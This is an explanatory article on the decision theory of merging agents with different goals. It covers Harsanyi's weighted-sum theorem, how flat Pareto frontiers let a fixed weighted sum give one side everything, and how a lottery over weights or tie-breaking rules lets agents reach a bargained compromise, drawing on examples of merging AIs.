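# Randomized mergers between agents: deciding by lottery whose goal wins, and the fairness of equal chances

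## What does it mean for agents to merge, and why would the result maximize a weighted sum?

In decision theory, a merger is an agreement by which two or more agents with different goals are replaced by a single merged agent, which receives their resources and acts for all of them. The idea took shape in discussions of advanced AI systems, which might be able to build and inspect one another in ways that people and companies cannot. Much of the theory is older and comes from welfare economics, which studies how a society should rank options when its members disagree. The standard method in both fields is to multiply each party's utility by a fixed weight and add up the results. In a randomized merger, a chance device such as a coin selects the merged agent's utility function.

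### Trading or merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began *trade or merge?*, a July post to a mailing list on advanced AI, with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, and bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but increases agency costs, roughly the losses when a company's managers pursue their own interests instead of its owners'.

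Two AIs could build a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Dai suggests this may work better than trade because the new AI creates no lasting agency costs, and the original AIs need to verify its goal only once, while building it. That seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an already running AI executes. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might get the same benefit if each adopted the combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they all had.

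Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, repeats the expectation that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people do. Much depends on the check during construction being as easy and reliable as Dai supposed.

Agents that don't merge may fight rather than trade peacefully. The entry *values handshakes*, which covers a closely related kind of bargain, quotes a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets another that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, each may lose everything, both spend resources on weapons, and the winner may be too weak to resist a third party. Both could expect to do better by agreeing on a shared goal, if they can find one that each prefers to fighting.

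### Utility functions, lotteries and the independence axiom

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, and its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ)

An agent maximizes expected utility if it always prefers the lottery for which this number is higher.

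An agent's utilities come from its own preferences. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least, with those utilities set at 1 and 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry has utility 0.5. If they are instead indifferent between the strawberry and a 10% chance of a banana with a 90% chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.1. Only the endpoints are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the agent's preferences between lotteries.

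John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, it finds L at least as good as N. Continuity means that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse, which rules out infinitely large differences in value.

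The fourth is the independence axiom, on which most of the dispute about fair lotteries turns. Write L ≽ M for "the agent finds L at least as good as M", and pL + (1 − p)N for a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Then for all lotteries L, M and N, and every p above 0 and up to 1:

L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N

Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus, but there is an even chance of a strike that stops both and leaves only a taxi. Under the axiom, the traveller must prefer "train, or taxi if there is a strike" to "bus, or taxi if there is a strike", because both plans lead to a taxi in a strike and the train is better otherwise. The axiom also implies that an agent indifferent between two options is indifferent between either of them and any lottery over the two.

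People do not always choose this way. *Why MEU?*, a textbook chapter on maximizing expected utility, gives a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Many people prefer £1000 for certain to a bet that pays £1000 on red, £1200 on green and nothing on blue. If red pays nothing in either option, many of the same people prefer £1200 on green to £1000 on green or blue. The two choices differ only in what red pays, and within each choice red pays the same in both options, so an expected-utility maximizer cannot have both preferences. The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them will, in some sequence of choices, end up with less than it could have had.

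### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the result that leads from these axioms to a weighted sum. Suppose that every individual maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that all of them use the same probabilities. Suppose also that Pareto indifference holds: if every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the group. Now take any utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ that represent the individuals in this way, and any W that represents the group. There are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

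W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The constant b has no effect on the ranking. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, points out that Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign, so a group could meet the condition while working against one of its members. Strong Pareto rules this out by requiring the group to strictly prefer one option to another whenever every individual finds it at least as good and at least one strictly prefers it. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) derives strictly positive weights from this condition when the same weights must apply to every combination of individual utilities.

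For two agents the proof takes a few lines, and the argument of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk runs roughly as follows. Scale each agent's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Write (x, y) for an outcome that gives the first agent utility x and the second agent utility y; by Pareto indifference the group ranks all outcomes with the same pair equally. Let the group's utility for (0, 0) be zero. Now compare an even lottery between (x, y) and (0, 0) with an even lottery between (x, 0) and (0, y). The first agent expects x/2 from either lottery and the second expects y/2, so both are indifferent, and the group must be indifferent too. Because the group maximizes expected utility, this gives

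W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y)

Both agents are also indifferent between (x, 0) and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability x and (0, 0) otherwise. So W(x, 0) = x W(1, 0), and likewise W(0, y) = y W(0, 1). The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The weights, W(1, 0) and W(0, 1), are the values the group places on giving one agent the best outcome and the other the worst.

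In the first lottery, the agents either both do well or both do badly, while in the second, one does well and the other does badly. A group that cared about equal results might want to treat the two lotteries differently, but the premises rule this out.

This short proof needs outcomes such as (x, 0) to be available, but the theorem does not. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a general proof by listing what each outcome is worth to each individual. If each individual's utility for outcome d equals their utility for a plus their utility for b minus their utility for c, then everyone is indifferent between an even lottery over a and b and an even lottery over c and d. Pareto indifference then fixes the group's utility for d. Once they set aside all such dependent outcomes, some choice of weights fits whatever preferences the group has over the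 rest. Peitler and Schlag also report a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof, though the theorem still holds. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) is milder, referring to implicit assumptions that the result does not need.

The original agents design the merged agent, so they have reason to make it meet the conditions. If it ever chose an option that they all liked less than some alternative, they would have done better to build it differently. The reason for Pareto indifference is less obvious. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would act on humanity's combined preferences, argues that if the merged agent prefers one of two options when the original agents are indifferent, it can end up choosing something they all like less. Suppose that the original agents are indifferent between A and B but the merged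 agent strictly prefers B, and that every original agent prefers some option C to another option D. Now suppose the merged agent must choose between two lotteries. The first gives A, with a tiny chance of C instead, and the second gives B, with the same tiny chance of D instead. Every original agent prefers the first lottery, but if the chance is small enough, the merged agent still chooses the second.

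The conclusion still holds approximately when the group departs slightly from unanimity. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets the group go against a unanimous preference if the group's utility for the option it favours is at most ε higher than its utility for the other. Some weighted sum of the members' utility functions is then within ε/2 of the group's utility function for every option.

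Shared probabilities matter much more. Dai's post proposed averaging the original agents' prior probabilities along with their utilities, but when both beliefs and goals differ, an agent built that way can act against the wishes of everyone it serves. Critch and Russell (2017) found in *Servant of Many Masters* that Pareto optimality in that case requires each party's weight to change over time, according to how well that party's prior fits what the agent observes. The parties can be expected to agree on the odds of a fair coin, and the cases below assume that they agree on all other probabilities too.

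Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights, partly because utility scales are arbitrary. Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten and dividing its weight by ten changes nothing. Even with the scales settled, one group could count its first member double and another could count everyone equally, and both would satisfy every premise. Peitler and Schlag need further axioms to conclude that a group should scale each individual's utility from 0 to 1 over the available options and then weight everyone equally. Some critics, especially Amartya Sen, also doubt that utilities derived from choices between lotteries measure welfare, as a utilitarian reading of the theorem requires. That objection matters less for a merger, because the parties are trying to satisfy their preferences and don't need a common measure of how well off they are.

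### What the agents can obtain together

The weights the original agents would accept depend on what they could get. Suppose two agents, A and B, want a single prize that they cannot divide, and each has utility 1 if it gets the prize and 0 otherwise. Dai described such a case in a comment under the forum post on Harsanyi's theorem. One agent cares only about whether 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, the other only about whether 90% becomes staples, and if they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning.

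The feasible set consists of all the combinations of expected utilities that the original agents could obtain together. Without lotteries there are three: (1, 0) if A gets the prize, (0, 1) if B does, and (0, 0) if nobody does. If the agents can obtain two combinations u and v, they can also hold a lottery that selects u with probability p and v otherwise. Their expected utilities are then pu + (1 − p)v, and varying p from 0 to 1 gives every point on the line segment from u to v. With lotteries, the feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. In the prize case it is a triangle with the three outcomes as its corners.

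The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither agent can gain without the other losing. Here it is the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where one of the agents is certain to get the prize, so their chances add up to 1.

The disagreement point is what the agents expect if they don't merge. In the prize case it is (0.3, 0.3), well inside the triangle, because a fight leaves a 40% chance that neither of them wins. Neither agent has reason to accept less than its disagreement utility, so Peitler and Schlag drop every option that would leave any agent below it. The remaining frontier runs from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3).

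All of these are expected utilities, so they describe the agents' prospects before anyone knows who wins. Economists call a judgement of those prospects ex ante, and they call a judgement of the results once the uncertainty is resolved ex post. A fair coin toss for the prize gives the agents (0.5, 0.5) ex ante. Ex post it gives them either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the same as if someone had handed the winner the prize. Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi starts from this contrast.

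*A fungibility theorem* gives a second, geometric argument for the weighted sum. Because the feasible set is convex, one can draw a straight line through any point on the frontier with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives a pair of nonnegative weights, and no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than that frontier point. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this argument does not assume that the group has a utility function, only that the agents want a result on the frontier. But other feasible points may lie on the same line and have the same weighted sum. In the prize case, the line through (0.5, 0.5) runs along the entire frontier, so under these weights giving A the prize outright has the same weighted sum as giving each agent an even chance.

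## Why can a fixed weighted sum give one side everything?

A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum picks the feasible point with the highest total. In the prize case, equal weights give every point on the frontier the same total, while any other weights make the total highest at one end. Whether two agents can reach a compromise by choosing weights therefore depends on the shape of the frontier.

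### Sliding a line across the feasible set

Give agent A the weight w and agent B the weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Plot A's expected utility, a, on the horizontal axis and B's, b, on the vertical axis. All the points with the same weighted sum c lie on the line

wa + (1 − w)b = c

which has slope −w/(1 − w). Raising c slides the line outward, up and to the right, without tilting it. The merged agent wants the highest c it can get, so its best options are the points where the line last touches the feasible set. A larger w makes the line steeper and moves the point of contact towards A's end of the frontier.

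If the frontier curves outward, the line last touches it at a single point, and a small change in the weights moves that point a short way. If part of the frontier is flat, the line can touch that part only at one of its ends, unless the slopes match exactly. If they do match, the line touches the whole stretch, and the merged agent is indifferent among all its points. An optimum at the end of a flat part is a corner solution. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents with different goals, likewise states that maximizing a weighted sum picks out either a specific point or an "affine subset" of the frontier, which here means a straight stretch of it.

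For a curved frontier, suppose that A and B divide one unit of a resource. A gets x and has utility √x, and B gets 1 − x and has utility √(1 − x). Each extra bit of the resource is worth less to an agent that already has a lot. The squares of the two utilities add up to 1, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle. To maximize w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x), set the derivative to zero:

w/(2√x) = (1 − w)/(2√(1 − x))

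The left side is the rate at which the weighted sum rises as A gets more, and the right side is the rate at which it falls as B gets less. As x grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so they are equal at exactly one point:

x = w²/(w² + (1 − w)²)

Equal weights give each agent half of the resource, while a weight of 3/4 on A gives A 90%. The agents can also bargain over the split first, then build a merged agent with the weights that produce it. To give A a share x, they set A's weight to w = √x/(√x + √(1 − x)). A coin toss would not help them here, because an even split gives each agent a utility of 0.71, while a fair toss for the whole resource gives each an expected utility of only 0.5.

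Now let each agent's utility equal its share, x for A and 1 − x for B. The weighted sum becomes

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

The weighted sum is a straight line in x. If w is above 1/2, more for A is always better, so A gets everything. If w is below 1/2, B gets everything. At exactly 1/2, x drops out of the formula, so all divisions are equally good.

If each agent's utility is its share raised to a power k between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/(1 − k)). The square-root case is k = 0.5, and the frontier gets flatter as k approaches 1.

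| Weight on A | A's share, k = 0.5 | A's share, k = 0.9 | A's share, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.49 | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | any |
| 0.51 | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 69% | 98% | 100% |

At k = 0.9 the agents can still reach any split by setting the weights precisely, but with linear utilities even exact weights can't single out an intermediate split.

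Every point on the frontier is still optimal for some weights, as the geometric argument for the weighted sum showed and *A.7 Multi-objective Optimization*, a textbook appendix, notes for convex problems in general. But on a flat part, the same weights make every point optimal, including the ends. Such ties are acceptable to an engineer who only wants to list the possible trade-offs, but two agents about to hand over everything they own need to know which of the tied points the merged agent will choose.

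### Paperclips and staples

Two months after suggesting that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case in which this fails. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but they can both fail, for example by fighting a war that devastates them both or by each converting half of the universe. So they could gain from cooperating, but the obvious compromise, an equal split, gives both of them utility 0.

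Suppose they build a third AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities and give it all their assets. This AI gets 1 for making enough paperclips and 1 for making enough staples. Let p be its chance of success if it puts everything into paperclips, and q its chance if it puts everything into staples. It gives all the resources to the likelier goal and none to the other, even if the difference is tiny. If paperclips have weight w and staples have weight 1 − w, it compares wp with (1 − w)q instead, and the goal with the larger value still gets everything.

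If both AIs know these chances before the merger, the one whose goal is less likely to succeed will refuse. Dai wrote that it should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success. But an expected-utility maximizer cannot strictly prefer an even lottery between the two goals to each goal for certain. If the merged AI is sure to achieve whichever goal it pursues, it values paperclips at w, staples at 1 − w, and an even lottery between them at the average, 1/2. At least one of the two goals is therefore worth as much as the lottery or more.

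Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may refuse to merge into another rational AI, yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. On this view, AIs that represent groups need not obey standard decision theory, and the definition of rationality needs expanding. Dai based this on two examples, the paperclip one and a second about AIs with different prior beliefs. The paperclip example supports the conclusion only if the AIs have no other way to get an even chance, such as tossing a coin before the merger to decide the new AI's goal.

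Dai's figure of close to 50% also depends on what would happen without a merger. An AI that would almost certainly lose a war should settle for much less. The later version of the example, in the comments under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, sets the disagreement point at (0.3, 0.3), so each AI should accept any merger that gives it more than a 30% chance.

Suppose a merged AI would be certain to achieve whichever goal it pursued. If w is above 1/2, the result is (1, 0), and the staple AI has no chance, though it would have had a 30% chance in a fight. If w is below 1/2, the same happens to the paperclip AI. Neither result is acceptable to both AIs. Both would accept any point between (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), but no weights single out any of those points.

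Some commenters were not troubled by this. One was content for an AI acting on humanity's behalf to leave some agents worse off if their goals were too all-or-nothing to allow compromise. Another pointed out that a rule against making anyone worse off would protect a kidnapper, who loses when the victim goes free. Dai answered that it matters whether the aim is altruism or bargaining. An altruist can decide that an agent's losses don't count for much, but an agent that can stop the project has a reason to do so if the project would make it worse off. Every party to a voluntary merger has that power, since it can refuse to join. The kidnapper example is a good ethical objection to the rule, but it doesn't make the losing AI any more likely to join.

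Dai then restated the problem without paperclips. Fairness, whether it comes from bargaining or from what people value, can put the most preferred result on a flat part of the Pareto frontier. In that case, no weighted sum gives that result a higher score than both ends of the flat part.

### Alice, Bob and the cakes

The problem can arise even when goals aren't all-or-nothing. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an example using cake, which is easy to divide. Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get, and they want to form one agent whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake between them gives the agent the same utility.

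Bob will reject the first of these arrangements and Alice the second. An indifferent merged agent could choose an even split, but it has no reason to prefer that to giving everything to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Alice and Bob could add a rule that ties are divided equally, but it would help only when the tie was exact.

Exact ties don't last. Suppose there are 100 cakes to deliver, and a cake sent to Alice has a 0.95 chance of arriving, while one sent to Bob has a 0.94 chance. With equal weights, the merged agent compares these plans:

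- Sending 50 cakes to each gives Alice 47.5 expected cakes and Bob 47, for a total of 94.5.
- Sending all 100 to Alice gives her 95 and Bob none, for a total of 95.

The weighted sum gives all the cakes to Alice. It takes 47 cakes from Bob to raise the total by half a cake. It is not biased against Bob, and it would do the same to Alice if the two chances were swapped.

Alice and Bob could adjust the weights to cancel the difference. The merged agent is indifferent again if Alice's weight is 0.94/(0.95 + 0.94), or about 0.4974. But if it then learns that Bob's deliveries arrive with probability 0.941, it sends everything to Bob. A capable agent will keep revising estimates like these, so no fixed weights will keep it indifferent. An outsider who wanted Alice to have the cakes could also exploit the near-tie by offering the merged agent a small bonus for sending them all to her, which it would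 accept.

Another possible repair is to give the merged agent a preference for even division that neither Alice nor Bob has. For example, it could maximize the sum of the square roots of their cakes. It would then split 100 cakes about evenly, and small differences in delivery would hardly matter. But suppose deliveries are certain and it has to choose between giving each of them 50 cakes and holding a fair lottery in which the winner gets 110 and the loser gets none. Alice and Bob both prefer the lottery, which gives each of them 55 cakes in expectation. The merged agent values the even split at 2√50, about 14.1, and the lottery at √110, about 10.5, so it chooses the split even though both of them prefer the lottery. The post on Harsanyi's theorem leaves out any extra term for equality because a designer who adds one risks building an AI that makes a choice everyone dislikes. The post also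 argues that if people dislike risk, their own utility functions already account for it.

### What makes a frontier flat

A flat part of the frontier is a stretch along which the agents can trade utility at a constant rate. Linear utilities produce one when the resource also changes hands at a constant rate, as the cakes do. The frontier curves if each further cake for Alice takes more work to make than her last, and the same is true for Bob, even if they both like every cake equally. When a share x of the kitchen's time yields √x cakes, the arithmetic is the same as in the square-root case above, and the merged agent bakes for both of them.

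Lotteries also create flat parts in the frontier, by filling in places where it curves inward. Suppose each agent's utility is the square of its share, so large shares are disproportionately valuable. An even split gives each agent 0.25. Without lotteries this is Pareto optimal, because neither agent can get more unless the other gets less. But a merged agent would not choose it under any weights. If the weights sum to 1, the even split always scores 0.25, while giving everything to the agent with the larger weight scores at least 0.5. *A.7 Multi-objective Optimization* warns that weighted sums can miss such points altogether when the problem is not convex. With lotteries, a fair coin toss for the whole resource gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, so the even split is no longer Pareto optimal. The new frontier is the straight line between the two outcomes where one agent gets everything.

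Thresholds are the extreme version of this. In Dai's examples, anything less than 60% or 90% of the universe is worth nothing, so the possible results are the same three points as in the prize case. The exact figure doesn't matter as long as the merged AI cannot meet both thresholds at once. If each AI needed only 40% of the universe, the merged AI could satisfy both.

Indivisible prizes have the same effect, because the agents can share such a prize only by sharing the chance of getting it. Adding a third option helps if it is good enough. Suppose A and B can give the prize to either of them, or sell it and split the money so that each gets utility m. If m is less than 1/2, a fair toss is better for both, so the sale is irrelevant. If m is 0.7, the sale becomes a corner of the frontier, and a merged agent will choose it for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. Unlike a tie, this choice survives small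 errors in the weights and estimates. A corner solution gives one side everything when the flat part of the frontier runs all the way to that side's best result, but a corner like the sale gives both sides something.

A fixed weighted sum can still give one agent everything when there is more than one prize. If two identical prizes are each worth 1 to whoever gets them, the possible payoffs to A and B are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). These lie on a straight line, so unequal weights give both prizes to the agent with the larger weight. A difference in tastes can prevent this. If one prize is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and the other is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, the merged agent will give each agent the prize it prefers, yielding (3, 3), unless one agent's weight is more than three times the other's.

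With the identical prizes, the merged agent can avoid an extreme result by favouring A in one decision and B in the other, so that each gets one prize. But as a general policy, this is wasteful. With the other pair of prizes, an agent that strongly favoured B when awarding the first and A when awarding the second would end up at (1, 1) instead of (3, 3). According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agents whose decisions contribute separately to everyone's utility miss gains from trade if they choose points where their frontiers have different slopes. To avoid this, they must all maximize the same weighted sum.

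Changing circumstances, like different tastes, can let both sides gain from a fixed weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob's kitchen can make either two cakes for Alice or one for Bob on half of all days, and either one for Alice or two for Bob on the other half. Dividing the kitchen's time evenly every day would give each of them an average of 0.75 cakes a day. A merged agent with equal weights bakes only for Alice on her good days and only for Bob on his, so each averages one. Both prefer this to an even split, even though one of them gets everything each day. The result is the same with unequal weights, unless one is more than double the other.

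Even if the kitchen opens only once, the expected numbers are the same as long as neither of them knows which kind of day it will be. One will end up with no cake, but both will accept the merger beforehand. The same could be true of Dai's AIs. The weaker one refuses because it knows its goal is less likely to succeed, and if neither knew which goal that was, both might agree. Another commenter made this argument in the thread where Dai gave the 30% example, saying that an AI could leave some people worse off as long as people could not predict who would lose. Dai agreed in part, but replied that they would have to be unable to predict this even if they knew every detail of the AI's design. Otherwise they could study the design before deciding, and anyone who found that they would lose could try to stop the project.

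## How does a randomized merger work?

In a randomized merger, the merged agent still maximizes a weighted sum, but chance decides which one. The original agents proceed in four steps:

1. They bargain over the Pareto frontier and agree on a target, a pair of expected utilities that both prefer to the disagreement point.
2. If the target lies within a flat part, they find the probability p for which it equals p times one end of that part plus 1 − p times the other.
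3. They run a chance device that picks the first end with probability p and the second end otherwise.
4. They build a merged agent whose utility function leads it to the end that came up, and transfer their resources to it.

Suppose A and B have agreed on (0.5, 0.5) in the prize case. This is half of (1, 0) plus half of (0, 1), so they toss a fair coin. If A wins, they build an agent that gives A's utility more weight, and it awards A the prize. If B wins, they do the reverse. Either way, the result is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. They have to toss the coin before building the agent, because an agent with fixed weights would have no reason to toss one.

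With a coin toss, the weights don't need to be exact. When Alice's and Bob's deliveries succeeded with probabilities 0.95 and 0.94, a merged agent with equal weights sent all 100 cakes to Alice. If they instead toss a fair coin and give the winner a weight of 0.6, the agent sends all the cakes to the winner, even if the delivery estimates change slightly. Before the toss, each of them expects the same number of cakes as from an even split.

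The two agents can run the lottery without trusting each other. Each secretly commits to a number from 0 to 99. They then reveal both numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. If at least one agent chose at random, every result is equally likely. For odds of 65 to 35 in A's favor, A wins on any result from 0 to 64.

### Reaching every point on the frontier

The forum user abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*, repeated the geometric argument for weighted sums. A commenter, jessicata, objected that it only rationalizes a choice afterwards, since an agent with the same weights might choose a different point. Another commenter, cousin_it, responded with a construction by which AIs with bounded utility functions could reach any point on the frontier. It has three parts:

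- A weighted sum reaches the pointed places.
- A weighted sum with a tie-breaking rule, such as "maximize U + V, and among the ties maximize U", reaches the ends of flat parts.
- A random choice between agents of these kinds reaches the points in between.

To prove that this works for two agents, let the feasible set be convex, closed and bounded, and let u be any point on the Pareto frontier. Some nonnegative weights make u optimal. Let F be the set of feasible points that tie with u under those weights. These points lie on a straight line, so F is either u alone or a line segment.

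If F is u alone, an agent with those weights chooses u.

If F is a segment and both weights are positive, one end of it is the tied point that A likes best, and the other is the one that B likes best. Call them e and f. An agent that breaks ties in A's favour chooses e, and one that breaks them in B's favour chooses f. Because u lies on the segment, u = pe + (1 − p)f, where

p = (A's utility at u − A's utility at f)/(A's utility at e − A's utility at f)

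A chance device that selects the first agent with probability p therefore gives both sides the expected utilities in u.

If F is a segment and B's weight is zero, all points in F give A the same utility. Only the point B likes best is Pareto optimal, so u must be that point. An agent that maximizes A's utility and breaks ties in B's favour chooses u. The same argument applies with A and B swapped, which completes the proof.

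jessicata doubted that the tie-breaking rules were necessary. On a frontier made of straight edges, every point is a mixture of corners, and ordinary weights already reach the corners. cousin_it had in mind a frontier that passes smoothly from flat to curved. For an example, let A and B have both an indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and one unit of a divisible resource, worth the square root of each agent's share. With equal weights, the merged agent halves the resource and doesn't care who gets the prize, so there is a flat part from (0.71, 1.71) to (1.71, 0.71). If A's weight is slightly higher, A gets the prize but also slightly more than half of the resource. No weights single out (1.71, 0.71), but an agent with equal weights that breaks ties in A's favour will choose it.

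Leaving out the tie-breaking rule lowers expected utility very little here. If the winner of a fair toss gets a weight of 0.51, each agent expects a utility of 1.2070 instead of 1.2071. cousin_it accepted that the rule may not matter when the options are finite.

A tie-breaking rule matters more when the winner's goal gets all the weight. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe two people and one unit each of two goods. The first person cares only about the first good. The second person's utility is the square root of their share of the first good, plus their share of the second. An agent that maximizes only the first person's utility gives them all of the first good and has no preference about what happens to the second, even if it is thrown away. A tie-breaking rule makes the agent give the second good to the second person. If the second person instead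 had a small positive weight, the agent would always give them some of the first good too, because the first small amounts are so valuable to them.

With more than two agents, one tie-breaking rule may not be enough. Che and colleagues proved that a point is Pareto optimal exactly when it remains after a sequence of at most n weighted-sum maximizations, where n is the number of agents. Each round keeps only the points with the highest weighted sum among those left from the previous round. Some weights can be zero in the early rounds, but all must be positive in the last. With three agents, for example, the first round might leave a flat face of the feasible set, the second an edge of that face, and the third a single corner.

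The construction extends to n agents. Any Pareto-optimal point lies inside a flat piece of the frontier, possibly just the point itself, and every point of that piece is Pareto optimal. The piece has at most n − 1 dimensions, since a piece with n dimensions would have points in its interior that everyone could improve on. By a theorem that goes back to Constantin Carathéodory in 1911, any point in a closed and bounded convex set of d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 of its corners. The agents therefore need a chance device with at most n results and, for each result, a sequence of at most n weighted sums that singles out the right corner. Three agents who want the same prize and agree on chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 need all three results.

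### Setting the odds

The construction can reach any target, so the agents have to bargain over the odds. With the disagreement point at (0.3, 0.3), both accept any chance between 0.3 and 0.7 that A's goal wins. Their bargaining positions are identical, so equal odds are the natural choice.

Now suppose that A is stronger and the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.2). A's chance p must lie between 0.5 and 0.8, and a fair coin would give A nothing that it couldn't already expect from a fight. A standard way to choose within this range is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the point at which the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point is largest. Here the product is

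(p − 0.5)(1 − p − 0.2) = (p − 0.5)(0.8 − p)

Its derivative is 1.3 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.65. A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and B's from 0.2 to 0.35. For any disagreement point (d, e) in the prize case, the formula is p = (1 + d − e)/2. Each agent gets its chance of winning a fight, plus half the chance that nobody would have won. The solution doesn't depend on utility scales, because multiplying one agent's utilities by ten just multiplies every product by ten.

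Another rule, dividing the chances in proportion to the agents' strength in a fight, would give A 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Both results lie on the Pareto frontier, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer either rule. Che and colleagues make this precise with a generalized Nash solution, in which each agent's gain has an exponent that represents its bargaining power. If the disagreement utilities are zero and every agent gets something, any Pareto-optimal point is the result of such a bargain, or of a sequence of them, for some choice of bargaining powers. In the prize case, agents with bargaining powers of 0.65 and 0.35 would agree on chances of 0.65 and 0.35. The solution doesn't explain why A should have that much power.

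The Nash solution also rewards threats. Suppose A can cut B's chance of winning a fight from 0.2 to zero without raising A's own chance. The formula then raises the probability that the merger adopts A's goal from 0.65 to 0.75, even though A never carries out the threat.

### A coin over weights or a coin over dictators

The agents could toss a coin for complete control, with the winner's goal becoming the merged agent's only goal. This is a coin over dictators. They could instead use a coin over weights, where they agree on a probability distribution over sets of weights for their goals and draw one set from it. If they put all the probability on a single set, they don't need a coin.

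In the prize case, the two methods give the same results. On a curved frontier, tossing a coin to choose a dictator is wasteful. In the square-root example, it gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.71. Randomizing between less extreme weights is also wasteful. If a coin toss decides whether A's weight is 0.75 or 0.25, the winner gets 90% of the resource and the loser gets 10%, so each agent's expected utility is 0.63.

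A lottery stays on the frontier only if all its possible results are optimal under the same set of weights. The lottery's weighted sum is the average of its results' weighted sums, and that average can equal the maximum only if every result reaches the maximum. The two ends of a flat part of the frontier meet this condition, but two different points on a curved part do not.

Sometimes the best target mixes a compromise with an outright win for one side. Suppose again that A and B can sell the prize and each get a utility of 0.7, and let the disagreement point be (0.6, 0.1). The Nash solution is then about (0.78, 0.52), on the line between the sale and a win for A. They can reach it with a lottery. With probability 0.74, they build an agent that weights their goals equally and sells the prize; otherwise, they build one that gives A a weight of 0.9 and awards A the prize. If the lottery could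 only choose whose goal the agent would follow exclusively, the Nash solution would be (0.75, 0.25), which lowers A's utility slightly and B's by more than half.

### The lottery as a fallback

In January 2010, Dai proposed a scheme for programming an AI to represent a group. It keeps the simplicity of choosing a dictator by coin flip but avoids much of the waste. The designers would build one AI for each member, with that member's utility function, and set a future date on which a random draw would give one of these AIs control of the universe. Until then, the AIs would negotiate under a supervising process that enforced their agreements. If they all agreed on a plan, it would not matter which one won the draw, because any winner would carry out the plan.

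In the square-root case, both AIs do better by agreeing to halve the resource, so both will sign. In the prize case, the draw already gives them (0.5, 0.5), which is on the frontier, so they have nothing to negotiate and the draw goes ahead. The designers don't need to know in advance which kind of frontier the AIs will face.

The draw also becomes the disagreement point, replacing the expected outcome of a fight. Dai counted this in its favour because it gives everyone equal bargaining power. One commenter replied that powerful members would never accept equal power, and Dai answered that the group could use some other distribution. A voluntary merger would often need one. In the prize case, an AI with a 0.5 chance of winning a fight gains nothing from an even draw, so the two AIs would also need to bargain over the odds of the draw.

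Here too, one AI could extract concessions from the others by threatening to do something terrible if it won the draw. Dai suggested putting a floor under each AI's utility function, at the value of the draw without any agreement, so that nothing the others threatened could count as a loss. But an AI with such a floor would also disregard real dangers and might accept a reckless plan.

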